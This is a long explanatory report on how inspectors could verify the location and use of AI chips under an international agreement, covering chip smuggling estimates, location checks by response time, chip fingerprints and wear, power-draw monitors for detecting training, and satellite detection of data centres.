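As a minimum for the scale of smuggling, Gatekeeper, the Supermicro-linked case and the Lui case together involve at least $970 million worth of goods that the defendants smuggled, tried to smuggle or allegedly smuggled. Lui's 27 servers cost about $281,000 each. Servers of this type usually hold eight H100s, which works out to about $35,000 per chip. At that price, $970 million would buy roughly 28,000 chips. The number of chips in these cases is probably somewhat lower, since some of the servers contained newer and more expensive models.

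Prosecutions cover only discovered smuggling. The total is about 56,000 chips if they account for half of all smuggled chips, and about 560,000 if they account for a twentieth. Nobody knows the share, so court records alone are not enough to estimate the total.

Chinese and Malaysian records of their server trade differ by $3.2 billion, which offers another way to estimate smuggling. If the whole gap consisted of H100 servers at Lui's price, it would represent about 91,000 chips. But part of the gap may have an innocent explanation, the figures cover only one route, and they omit servers that smugglers declare as something else.

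Epoch AI's April 2026 study of diversion and resale covered a much larger quantity, 660,000 H100-equivalents. If the true total is near that figure, the three prosecutions account for about 4% of it. A range from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand undeclared chips would be of little use to an inspector trying to determine how many a country had, because even the lower end is enough for several clusters of 5,000.

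### Locating a chip by its response time

A chip that reports its own location would leave less to paperwork. Satellite positioning works poorly inside buildings, and the operator could feed the receiver a false signal. The alternative, which Scher and Thiergart describe, is to time the chip's answers to servers in known places. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond, so if a server receives the answer t milliseconds after sending its question, the distance d in kilometres is at most

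d = 300 × t / 2

since the signal has to travel both ways. An answer to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 750 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip there could not answer in less than about 17 milliseconds. Forwarding the message through another computer would only add time and make the chip look more distant.

The real distance is usually much shorter than the limit because light travels through optical fibre at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables take detours, and the chip needs time to calculate its signature. A signature that takes 3 milliseconds adds 450 km to the limit.

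Network delays can make the result useless, but they can't make a distant chip appear close. If a busy network delays the reply from Kuala Lumpur to 40 milliseconds, the maximum possible distance grows to 6,000 km, which no longer rules out China. Inspectors can repeat the measurement many times and use the fastest reply. With several servers, they can also draw a circle around each one and look for the chip where the circles overlap.

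A chip's response time can show that a chip sold to Malaysia has not gone to China. It cannot show which side of the strait between Malaysia and Singapore the chip is on, because a kilometre changes the response time by less than a hundredth of a millisecond. Scher and Thiergart see this imprecision as a possible advantage, since a government may accept a check that reveals only a chip's general location. The check also doesn't require inspectors to visit. The equipment could be built into new chips or added beside existing ones as a second processor.

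Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the chip's secret key the main security problem. Unresponsive chips are also a problem. If 2% of 100,000 registered chips are switched off or under repair at any time, 2,000 will not respond. An agreement would need to specify how long a chip may remain unresponsive before somebody has to look for it.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The United States is close to requiring some form of tracking. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia staff had told him tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's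 Doubts* (2026) quotes him summarizing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster added that they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

By November the Senate had included the bill in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last committee chairman whose consent the bill needed had agreed in early December to keep it in the final package. Eastland noted that Congress still had to pass the package, as it has done every year for half a century.

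The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Newsroom America lists facility inspections, company statements and location signals among the ways to comply. The choice matters because signals from the chip would make replicas useless, while inspections that rely on labels, or statements by the buyer, would leave the weakness that the defendants in the Supermicro-linked case allegedly exploited. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached a prohibited user, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

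On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free tracking software, Fleet Intelligence (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software combines server data with response times to assess whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia can then verify the chips' identities and locations when the Commerce Department audits a customer. The company also plans physical checks after delivery. It has disclosed no penalties for customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

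The announcement weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, at least with customers who cooperate. But Fleet Intelligence covers only a little over 100,000 chips, probably less than 1% of the world's AI computing power. Operators also have to install it themselves. A cloud company has good reason to do so if it wants to keep buying from Nvidia, but the owner of a smuggled server has strong reasons to avoid it.

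### Chips outside the register

If registered chip 4,711 should be in Kuala Lumpur but does not respond to a signal, and inspectors do not find it there, they know that it is missing but not where it is.

A chip that was never registered leaves no gap in the register to investigate. An American register, for example, would not include Huawei's processors. If the register was otherwise complete, an unregistered chip's absence from it would be strong evidence against the owner, but inspectors would first have to find the chip by some other means.

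## Fingerprints and wear inside the silicon

Inspectors who find an unregistered chip would want to know whether they have seen it before under another label, and whether anyone has used it. The electrical behaviour of its transistors can help answer both questions, because it differs slightly from one chip to the next and changes with use. A teardown would answer neither, since chips made from the same masks have the same layout, used or new.

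### Why no two chips are quite alike

A transistor is a switch that turns on when the voltage at its control electrode (the gate) passes a threshold. Factories cannot control exactly how many impurity atoms end up in each transistor, so the threshold varies a little even between neighbouring transistors on the same die. A working chip still calculates correctly, but some of its signals arrive a few trillionths of a second earlier or later than the same signals in another chip.

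A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that turns such differences into an identifier. According to *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation* (2026), even the manufacturer cannot predict or control these differences, so it cannot deliberately make a second chip with the same identifier.

One common type of fingerprint uses static memory (SRAM). Each memory cell stores a bit in two circuits that hold each other in opposite states. When the power comes on, the circuit with the lower threshold usually switches first, which decides whether the cell starts as a 0 or a 1. In *Silicon Dating* (2020), Williams, Lind and colleagues recorded the start-up values of 18 microcontrollers, the small processors inside appliances and machines, 51 times each. On average, 88% of the cells started with the same value every time. A given cell's start-up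 value varies unpredictably between chips.

Two different chips therefore agree on about half of their cells by chance. If an inspector compares 1,000 cells with an earlier record, the right chip might differ in 50 places and a wrong one in about 500. The wide margin is useful because temperature, supply voltage and ageing can flip some bits.

Software can also measure a chip's irregularities without a special circuit. This matters for the millions of AI chips already in use, since nobody can add a circuit to a finished die. *CPU-Auth* (2026) describes the resulting fingerprints as less secure than a dedicated component that stores secret keys, but cheaper and easier to use on a large scale.

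### Telling 24 H200s apart

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tried this on Nvidia's H200, a graphics processing unit (GPU), the most common kind of AI chip. They wanted an alternative to the chips' secret keys, which someone with physical access and advanced lab equipment might be able to extract.

Their program makes the chip's many processing units race to increase a shared counter. Each unit records the number it finds there, which shows when it arrived relative to the others. Because of small physical differences, some units tend to arrive before others, and after many rounds the combined results form a fingerprint. A number called a seed determines which part of each unit is used in a round and how long it waits. A new seed produces a new fingerprint, so the operator cannot reuse an old answer.

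Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s through a cloud marketplace and ran the program ten times per seed on each chip, using two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each chip and seed, they treated eight runs as the register and two as a later check, then matched each new fingerprint to the closest registered one. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%), while guessing would succeed about 4% of the time. When they used the better match from a pair of runs, they identified every chip correctly, with a lower confidence limit of 98.5%.

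It is uncertain how well this would work with a large register. Twenty-four chips form 276 pairs. Even if the test confused none of them, the true rate of confusion could be about 1%, treating the pairs as independent. That rate would be low enough to check whether a chip is the one the operator says it is, since a substitute would pass only once in 100 attempts. But an inspector looking up an unknown chip among 10 million would find about 100,000 that resembled it. Using more seeds would reduce the expected number of false matches, to 0.1 with four seeds if the errors for different seeds are independent.

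Tee and Happel have not tested whether a fingerprint survives transport, a restart or a change of temperature. Nvidia does not publish the details of its designs, so they developed the program by trial and error, and there is no good theory for predicting how the fingerprint will age. They also have not ruled out that someone could simulate a chip well enough to imitate its fingerprint.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) provides some evidence on stability, although with another method. Alpay and Alpay measured how long each processing unit of an Nvidia RTX 5090 took to fetch data from memory, once a minute for six hours at full load. The typical variation was only 0.025% of the average time, but six hours is a short part of a chip's life. Their test also distinguished the RTX 5090 from another chip without error. However, the two were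 different products with different numbers of processing units, so this does not show that the method can tell two chips of the same model apart.

The time it takes to run a fingerprint is a problem for checks that locate a chip by its response time. If a 2.9-second run varies by 1%, the uncertainty is 29 milliseconds, or 4,350 km in distance. Tee and Happel acknowledge that a usable fingerprint needs a consistent running time.

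### The need for an earlier record

Fingerprints would be most useful against a country that swaps registered chips for secretly imported ones of the same model, because the new chips' fingerprints would not match. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a secure identity for each chip, such as a stored key or a PUF, is one to three years away.

Somebody has to record the fingerprints beforehand, and Tee and Happel propose doing so before the chips are sold. Inspectors would need about 1,830 seeds to check a chip daily for five years using each seed only once. With eight runs per seed, registration would occupy the chip for a manageable period of almost 12 hours.

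Inspectors could run the same software on chips that have already been sold and are in declared data centres. This would let them recognise a chip at later visits, but would not show where it had been before. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls existing AI chips a challenge for tracking, but suggests that inspectors could perhaps verify the locations and owners of many of them retroactively. That would not include a chip in a hidden warehouse, and its fingerprint would not match any in the register.

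An inspector can learn a chip's model without a record of that chip. Alpay and Alpay found that three generations of Nvidia's data-centre chips had distinct patterns of memory delays. In the newest, the B200, the 148 processing units fell into two groups of 74, because the B200 consists of two dies and data takes longer to cross between them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes another method, which relies on tiny rounding differences in a chip's calculations. These identify the model but not the individual chip. An inspector could use either method to expose a cheaper chip labelled as an H200, provided the operator switches it on and lets the inspector run a program on it.

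### How use slows a chip

While a transistor is on, the electric field at its gate slowly creates defects in and around a thin insulating layer, and electric charge collects there. This raises the threshold voltage needed to turn the transistor on, so it switches more slowly. Engineers call this bias temperature instability. *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) explains that it progresses faster at higher voltages and temperatures, and in transistors that are on more of the time. A transistor partly recovers when it is off.

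A chip's transistors slow down with wear, but its owner normally doesn't notice. Manufacturers run chips below their maximum speed, typically with a margin of 5 to 10%, according to Vakil, Niknia and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Assisted Side Channel Delay Test for Detection of Recycled ICs*. The margin keeps a chip working correctly for an average of five to seven years as it slows.

A ring oscillator can measure the slowdown. It consists of an odd number of inverters, circuits that turn a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0, connected in a loop. An odd number of reversals never settles, so the signal keeps changing at the frequency

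f = 1 / (2 · n · t)

where n is the number of inverters and t is the time each takes to switch. If ageing makes t 0.05% longer, the frequency falls by about 0.05%. This is easy to detect. An oscillator that completes 200 million cycles per second will complete 100 million in half a second, and a loss of 0.05% is 50,000 cycles.

The cause of the loss is harder to establish, because temperature and supply voltage also affect the frequency. *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (2025), a review of reliable chip design, says engineers must periodically recalibrate the sensors to confirm that ageing alone is responsible.

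Vakil and colleagues describe two designs for recognising used chips. One has a pair of oscillators, one always running and the other mostly idle, so a growing difference between their frequencies indicates use. The result can be inaccurate because manufacturing variation makes the oscillators differ even when new. The other design permanently stores an oscillator's original frequency on the chip for later comparison.

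Williams and colleagues cite an accuracy above 99% for ring-oscillator sensors within a month of moderate use. They knew of no systems with hardware for detecting age. But *Switching Frequency as FPGA Monitor* (Lanzieri, Butkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that IBM had built a monitor for this kind of ageing into one of its processors, and that the oscillators in four of those systems slowed noticeably over 500 days. A manufacturer could therefore include such a sensor in future AI chips if an agreement required it.

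### Chips from a particle accelerator

Much of the early research aged chips artificially with heat or high voltage. Researchers in Hamburg had access to chips that had aged while in service in the tunnel of the European XFEL particle accelerator. These were field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose circuits users can rearrange with software, so the researchers could add ring oscillators long after the chips left the factory.

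For *Studying the Degradation of Propagation Delay on FPGAs at the European XFEL*, Lanzieri, Butkowski and colleagues (2024) put 100 oscillators on each of 298 FPGAs that had run since 2017, and on seven spares that had never left storage. The used chips were significantly slower. Chips that had received higher radiation doses in the tunnel had aged more, so radiation explains part of the difference, and chips in an ordinary data centre might show a smaller one.

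In the follow-up, the team measured the 298 positions twice, six months apart. More than 90% of the oscillators had slowed, by a median of about 0.05%. Some had become faster, possibly because a software change had reduced the use of those areas of the chips. Engineers had replaced the chip in one position between the two measurements, and the replacement's oscillators ran 11.24% slower than the original's. The replacement had been used at another facility, so wear may explain some of the difference. Even so, the difference between the two chips was more than 200 times the typical slowdown over six months. An inspector who measured a single chip's frequency without a baseline could easily mistake a slow new chip for a used one.

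### Estimating use from memory

Williams and colleagues found a way to do without the baseline. The start-up values of SRAM are useful for identification because one side of each cell has a lower threshold. Holding a bit for a long time wears only one side, so a cell that has mostly held a 0 becomes more likely to start as a 1. Simple software stores more 0s than 1s, and in five typical programs the average bit was 1 only 23% of the time. New memory starts with roughly equal numbers of both, so a surplus of 1s at start-up is a sign of use.

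The researchers ran the programs on microcontrollers at 80 °C and at 4.75 volts instead of 3.3. They calculated that this aged the memory 280 times faster than normal, so 156 hours were equivalent to five years. They could tell used chips from new ones with 84.1% accuracy without knowing which program had run, and with 92.0% accuracy when they knew. These figures come largely from simulation, because the team aged only one chip per program and used the measured changes to model 1,000 used devices.

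At 84.1% accuracy, the method would wrongly classify about 17% of new chips as used, so a positive result from a single chip is too weak to support an accusation. Testing a large batch would give much clearer evidence. If an owner says a crate contains unused spares, inspectors could test 100 of them and expect about 17 positive results if the owner is telling the truth, or about 85 if the chips have run for years.

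Much of the evidence also remains after the chips are switched off. After six weeks without power, accuracy had fallen by only about 7%. Williams and colleagues concede that a determined counterfeiter could reverse some of the wear, but doing this for many chips would be slow and expensive.

Later work has tried to estimate how long a chip has run. Lanzieri, Kietzmann and colleagues (2023), in *Ageing Analysis of Embedded SRAM on a Large-Scale Testbed Using Machine Learning*, read the memory of 154 boards that researchers across France had used for two to 18 months in total. Their best estimates had an average error of 24%, or about three months for a chip with a year of use. They had booking records but did not know exactly what each board had done, which may account for some of the error.

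Wear is a less reliable measure of time than the americium that dated North Korea's plutonium. Americium builds up at a rate that does not depend on storage or handling. In the formula that Williams and colleagues used for their microcontrollers, a 5% increase in voltage doubles the rate of ageing. To convert wear into hours, an inspector would therefore need to know the voltages and temperatures at which the chip had run.

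The formula also implies that wear increases with the fourth root of time. The first month of use causes about 45% of the wear that a chip accumulates in two years, while a 25th month adds about 1%. If AI chips age similarly, an inspector could easily tell that a supposedly new chip had run for a month. But a forbidden 30-day training run on chips that had done two years of lawful work would be almost impossible to notice.

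### Old data in rented chips

Wear depends on the values a circuit has held, so the wear can also preserve some of that data. Drewes, Althoff and colleagues demonstrated this in *Pentimento* (2023) on FPGAs that Amazon rents out through its cloud.

In the laboratory, the researchers began with a new FPGA in an oven at 60 °C. They set 64 of its internal connections to random values of 0 or 1 and left them for 200 hours. They then measured how long a rising and a falling signal took to travel along each connection. The difference between these times had shifted in opposite directions for 0s and 1s. On the longest connections, which a signal takes 10,000 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to cross, the shift was 10 to 11 picoseconds. When the researchers reversed the values for another 200 hours, the traces of the 1s disappeared within 30 to 50 hours, while those of the 0s took more than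 200.

The shifts on Amazon's chips were at most about 2 picoseconds, probably because the chips were already worn and the temperature was not constant. The team could still extract data. In one experiment they left the values in place for 200 hours without taking measurements, as if another customer had rented the chip, and then observed it for 25 hours. The connections that had held a 1 recovered in a recognisable way. Amazon erases the data stored on its FPGAs between customers, but this does not remove the wear.

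An inspector would probably struggle to detect a forbidden training run in the same way. Drewes and colleagues needed the same chip soon after its previous use, had to know exactly which connections had held the data, and needed that data to have stayed constant for many hours. *Chypothermia* (2026), which presents a different way of extracting data from chips, adds that such methods typically require the examiner to run their own code on the device afterwards. An FPGA user can build a timing sensor around a chosen connection, but a GPU user can't because the chip's circuits are fixed.

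Training also adjusts a model's weights at every step, and the same circuits handle one set of numbers after another, so the wear would reflect an average of everything that had passed through. Drewes and colleagues mention neural-network weights as a possible target, but they mean weights that stay in one place on an FPGA. They imprinted 64 bits, while a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights contains more than a trillion.

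### Fingerprints and wear on the five tests

| Test | Fingerprint | Wear |
|---|---|---|
| Does it arise without the operator's cooperation? | Yes, during manufacture | Yes, whenever the chip runs |
| Does it last? | Probably, but nobody has tested AI chips over years | Partly, since some of it fades within hours or days |
| Does it spread? | No | No |
| Is it specific? | To one chip, but not to what the chip did | To use, but not to forbidden use |
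| Can an outsider read it without an earlier record? | Only the model | Sometimes, at least on microcontrollers |

Computing leaves physical residue, including wear on the chip. An owner cannot run a chip without ageing it, so wear passes the first test as well as plutonium dust does. It differs from dust on the third test, because a raised threshold voltage stays in its transistor and inspectors have to find the chip before they can measure the change.

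They would usually also need help to read it. An inspector must read the start-up values of a chip's memory before the start-up software overwrites them, which on an AI chip would probably require the manufacturer's help. Some methods require less help. *Ageing Monitoring for Commercial Microcontrollers Based on Timing Windows* (2026) detects wear on off-the-shelf chips by finding the highest speed at which they still work properly. Safa, Mosavirik and Tajik (2023), in *Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis*, sent radio-frequency signals into a circuit board's power supply and measured the reflections. The reflections from artificially aged microcontrollers differed from those of genuine samples, but the researchers had aged only one chip from each of two product families and needed the genuine samples for comparison.

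These measurements of wear come from microcontrollers, FPGAs and one IBM processor, and no comparable measurement of a used AI chip has come to light. Visible wear seems likely, since AI chips run hot and often work around the clock. *Asymmetric Transistor Aging Under Thermal Gradients* (2026) finds that realistic temperature differences within a chip can greatly amplify uneven ageing, and it cites a 2023 study on the effects of such ageing in GPUs. Somebody would still have to test many GPUs with known histories before an inspector could rely on wear measurements.

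With such data, wear could provide evidence against an owner's claim that a crate of chips had never left storage. If the owner then claimed that the chips had been used for a year to design drugs, nothing yet measured in a transistor would disprove it.

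## Current, heat and power: signals that end when the chip stops

Inspectors have a better chance of telling drug design from forbidden training if they can monitor a chip while it is running. A transistor uses a little energy each time it switches, so the current flowing into a chip rises and falls with its calculations. The owner cannot prevent this, and inspectors can measure the current with a sensor on the power cable, without relying on the owner's software.

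### Why training, serving and idling draw different currents

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each training step has three phases. In the forward pass, the chip calculates the model's predictions. In the backward pass, it calculates how each weight should change to reduce the errors in those predictions, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. In the optimizer update, it changes the weights.

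Training a model takes about three times as much energy per token as serving it, because serving needs only the forward pass, while training also needs a backward pass. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) argues that no disguise can remove this difference without stopping the training. But training on one million tokens uses about as much energy as serving three million, so an outsider, who does not know how many tokens a chip has processed, cannot tell the two apart from total energy use alone.

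How the current changes over time is more informative than the total. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that training is easiest to recognize by its optimizer update, when the chip updates the weights. During the update, the chip moves a lot of data but does little arithmetic, so it spends much of the time waiting for memory and the current dips. The dip recurs with each update.

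Serving has no such dip. The chip first reads a user's whole question, which keeps its arithmetic circuits busy, and then writes the answer one token at a time, mostly waiting for memory. Questions arrive at irregular times and differ in length, so the current has no fixed rhythm. An idle chip draws little current.

### Recognising training on a single chip

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200. The probe senses the magnetic field of the current, so nobody has to cut the cables. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models in training and in use, and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

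The probe took ten million measurements per second, but Gargiulo and Kulp found that accuracy hardly changed when they kept only one in 256. Inspectors could therefore use much cheaper equipment. But the test conditions were also favourable, because every training recording contained at least one complete optimizer update, while five seconds taken at random from a real training run might not contain one.

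Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once per second, so it needs no external sensor. From 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, it learned to separate training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. On a type of GPU left out of the learning data, it classified undisguised work correctly at least 99.4% of the time. Inspectors may therefore not need a new classifier for each new chip.

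Built-in readings reach inspectors through software the operator controls, so the operator could tamper with them. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their result would hold against a dishonest operator only if the chip's hardware protected the readings. An external probe avoids this problem, but somebody has to install it on the chip and guard it. In both studies, accuracy fell for some kinds of disguised training.

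Honest operators would also set off many false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected 98.9% of training but misclassified other work as training about 3.1% of the time. Suppose 100 of 100,000 chips are secretly training a model. The classifier would flag about 99 of them and about 3,100 others, so only about one flagged chip in 32 would be training. Inspectors could watch the flagged chips for longer, but this would not clear a chip whose lawful work always resembles training.

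### A monitor that knows only the permitted work

A classifier of this kind needs examples of forbidden workloads. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead tried a monitor that learns only the workloads the operator has declared and flags anything else, so it needs no examples of how an operator might disguise a forbidden one.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200 while it trained a model, served it, sat idle or did work unrelated to AI. The monitor divides the current into five-second windows and describes the shape of each with 25 numbers. Kimpson fitted it only to windows of permitted work (reading prompts, writing answers and idling), and it scores how unusual each new window is compared with those. It flags a window if the score exceeds a threshold, which was set using separate recordings of permitted work.

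The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. In a more realistic, continuous test, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training, lasting from about five seconds to four minutes, among declared serving on the test day. The recordings cut four episodes short, and the monitor detected all the other 188.

The median delay was 3.0 seconds. An alarm starts when three of five successive windows look unusual, and a new window begins every second, so the monitor could hardly have responded faster. In 47 episodes an alarm was already on when the training began. Kimpson counted these as detected but calculated the delay only from episodes that set off a new alarm.

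During 8.8 hours of declared work on the same day, the monitor raised one false alarm, while the chip was idle. The chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and served the model for only 28.5 minutes, which is too short to show that false alarms are rare while it is serving. The absence of alarms in that time is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.3 per hour (the usual 95% limit, which is about 3 divided by the 0.475 hours observed). Even the idle rate of one alarm in 8.35 hours would produce about 1,200 false alarms per hour in a data centre with 10,000 idle chips.

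An alarm shows only that the chip's work differs from what was declared. When the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which gives inspectors a reason to investigate but does not prove a violation.

All of this comes from one chip and one model with 168 million weights. A 70-billion-weight model is more than 400 times as large. A company that serves many models to changing numbers of users would also have to declare and record far more kinds of work, and nobody knows yet how well the monitor would work under those conditions.

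### When the reference recording is wrong

The recordings of permitted work are the monitor's reference, and inspectors have to make them on the operator's own chip. If they forget a declared activity, the monitor is useless, but the false alarms soon make the mistake obvious. When Kimpson left idling out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

A corrupted reference is more dangerous. If it contains forbidden training, the monitor may classify training as normal. The monitor then misses hidden training and raises no alarm on declared work, so its output looks the same as it would with an honest operator.

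Inspectors therefore have to witness the recordings and make sure the chip does nothing else during them. They can also run some training themselves and check the monitor reacts. One of Kimpson's monitors had failed silently, and it flagged only 0.17% of such known training, while the working version flagged all of it. A monitor can pass this test by recognising obvious training and still miss training that looks more like the permitted work.

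The reference also has to cover several days. In an exploratory check, a reference from a few minutes of serving flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Kimpson likens the reference to the template in warhead verification, where inspectors have to establish that a reference item is genuine before comparing a warhead with it. A laboratory can identify plutonium without a reference from the plant.

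### One meter for a whole building

A meter on a building's main supply would be easier to install and guard than 10,000 probes. It might also be enough to detect large training runs, because power use drops about once a second, when all the chips training a model switch from calculating to exchanging results.

Suppose the power draw of 10,000 chips swings by 200 watts each. If the chips swing together, the building's demand swings by 2 megawatts. If they serve different users independently, most of the swings cancel out, and the typical combined swing is 200 watts times the square root of 10,000, or 20 kilowatts.

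Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a method to find this rhythm. The slowest chip sets the pace, so the rhythm drifts when a chip overheats or a network link becomes congested. To follow the signal as its frequency changes, they borrowed a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave research. With a meter that takes at least two readings per second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute observations, and it gave false alarms in 1% of observations without training.

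Even with the most effective disguise tested for the rhythm, the method detected at least 87% of training runs over a day of observation. In small-scale tests, that disguise also required 93 to 267% more computing power to train an equally good model. A government might accept this, but it would need roughly two to four times as many chips to finish in the same time.

These detection rates come from simulated power data. When Ansari reviewed the subject in April 2026, no published study had given a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. The simulation now gives one, but nobody has yet tested it in a working data centre. Kimpson and colleagues also warn that the meter detects a regular cycle, whatever causes it, so other loads with a similar cycle would trigger it.

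A power meter is much worse at measuring how much computation took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a companion paper, points out that the energy per operation depends on the format and values of the numbers and on the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. In the worst case on Nvidia's older A100, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. (The figure can exceed 100% because chips process less precise numbers faster.) When inspectors could also re-run the declared work and impose further restrictions, the hidden work they could not rule out fell to 5.9%, which would make power readings far more useful in accounting for chip-hours.

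### Large data centres from above

All these sensors have to be on a chip or building that inspectors already know about. To find an unknown one, inspectors would have to look for signs visible from outside. Almost all the electricity a data centre uses leaves it as heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is often bigger than a warehouse or factory of the same size would need.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre in satellite images: cooling units with fans on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Analysts can estimate the site's power by multiplying the number of cooling units by the capacity of each, then subtracting the heat that does not come from computers.

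At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the images showed seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. Epoch AI's model estimated their capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the cooling water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which corresponds to about 212 megawatts. Most estimates are less accurate. Epoch AI expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, so if the estimate is 200 megawatts, the true figure is probably between 143 and 280. The model produced an impossible estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because two types of cooling equipment were confused.

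The search has improved quickly. In November 2025, Epoch AI's catalogue covered about 15% of the world's AI computing power, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. Most of the catalogue concerns the United States, and analysts have not yet got to many sites elsewhere, so the remaining data centres are not necessarily hidden.

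Even so, if such a search finds nothing, that is weak evidence that a country has no secret cluster. Suppose an observer thinks a secret cluster is 20% likely, and the search would find it 46% of the time. Finding nothing lowers the probability only to about 12%. The real figure would probably be higher, because Epoch AI relies heavily on news, permits and company announcements, which a government could withhold.

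Some large sites lack the usual visible signs. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips. It expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in the same space. Operators in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates may also put substations indoors, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

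Heat is another possible sign. A 10-megawatt data centre with a floor area of 2,000 square metres releases 5 kilowatts per square metre, about five times as much as strong sunlight delivers. Much of this heat leaves as warm air or water vapour, so the roof may not be unusually hot. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, SatVu claims that satellite heat images can reveal when a data centre starts running, but SatVu sells these images, and there is little independent evidence. Epoch AI sometimes uses heat images from drones for the same purpose. Drones can get much closer than satellites, but a government can keep them out of its airspace.

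### Smaller and more efficient clusters

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how these signs change as a cluster shrinks:

| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Power | Typical cooling | Where similar equipment is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Only 3% of smaller US commercial buildings have a cooling tower |
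| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Small outdoor units beside a 12-metre container | 43% of US commercial buildings have comparable units |

Researchers have concluded that satellites can reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts if nobody tries to hide them. This limit is based on one study, in which an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Four sites are too few to establish that small data centres are invisible, because a classifier that recognised half of them would still miss all four about 6% of the time.

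Other analysts set the limit higher. The Federation of American Scientists concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, and Epoch AI says it may miss many below 100 megawatts. The limits may differ partly because recognising a data centre in a picture of the right building is easier than finding that building in a whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if the owner hides the site, inspectors cannot rule out even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

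Electricity demand is similarly limited as evidence of AI training. Ansari reports that training BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours per day, or 150 kilowatts on average. Millions of ordinary commercial customers use about that much. A steady demand of 10 megawatts is more noticeable, but aluminium smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run day and night. So do cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 of them in the United States, with an average capacity of about 75 megawatts. An inspector could use a utility's records to list buildings to visit, but not to tell which of them train AI models.

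As chips become more efficient, clusters with the same computing power need less electricity and move down the table. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, estimates that the site has computing power equal to 199,000 H100s and uses 237 megawatts for its computers. Epoch AI expects 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 12 megawatts at the 2026 ratio and 4.4 megawatts at the 2028 ratio. Satellites could probably reveal such a cluster today, but by 2028 it might be below the 10-megawatt limit.

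### What remains after the chips stop

A month after a forbidden training run, inspectors could no longer measure the current it drew or photograph its heat, whereas plutonium dust would still be there decades later. The chips would be slightly more worn, but inspectors could not tell from the wear which model the chips had trained. They would need a sensor in place beforehand to detect the run itself.

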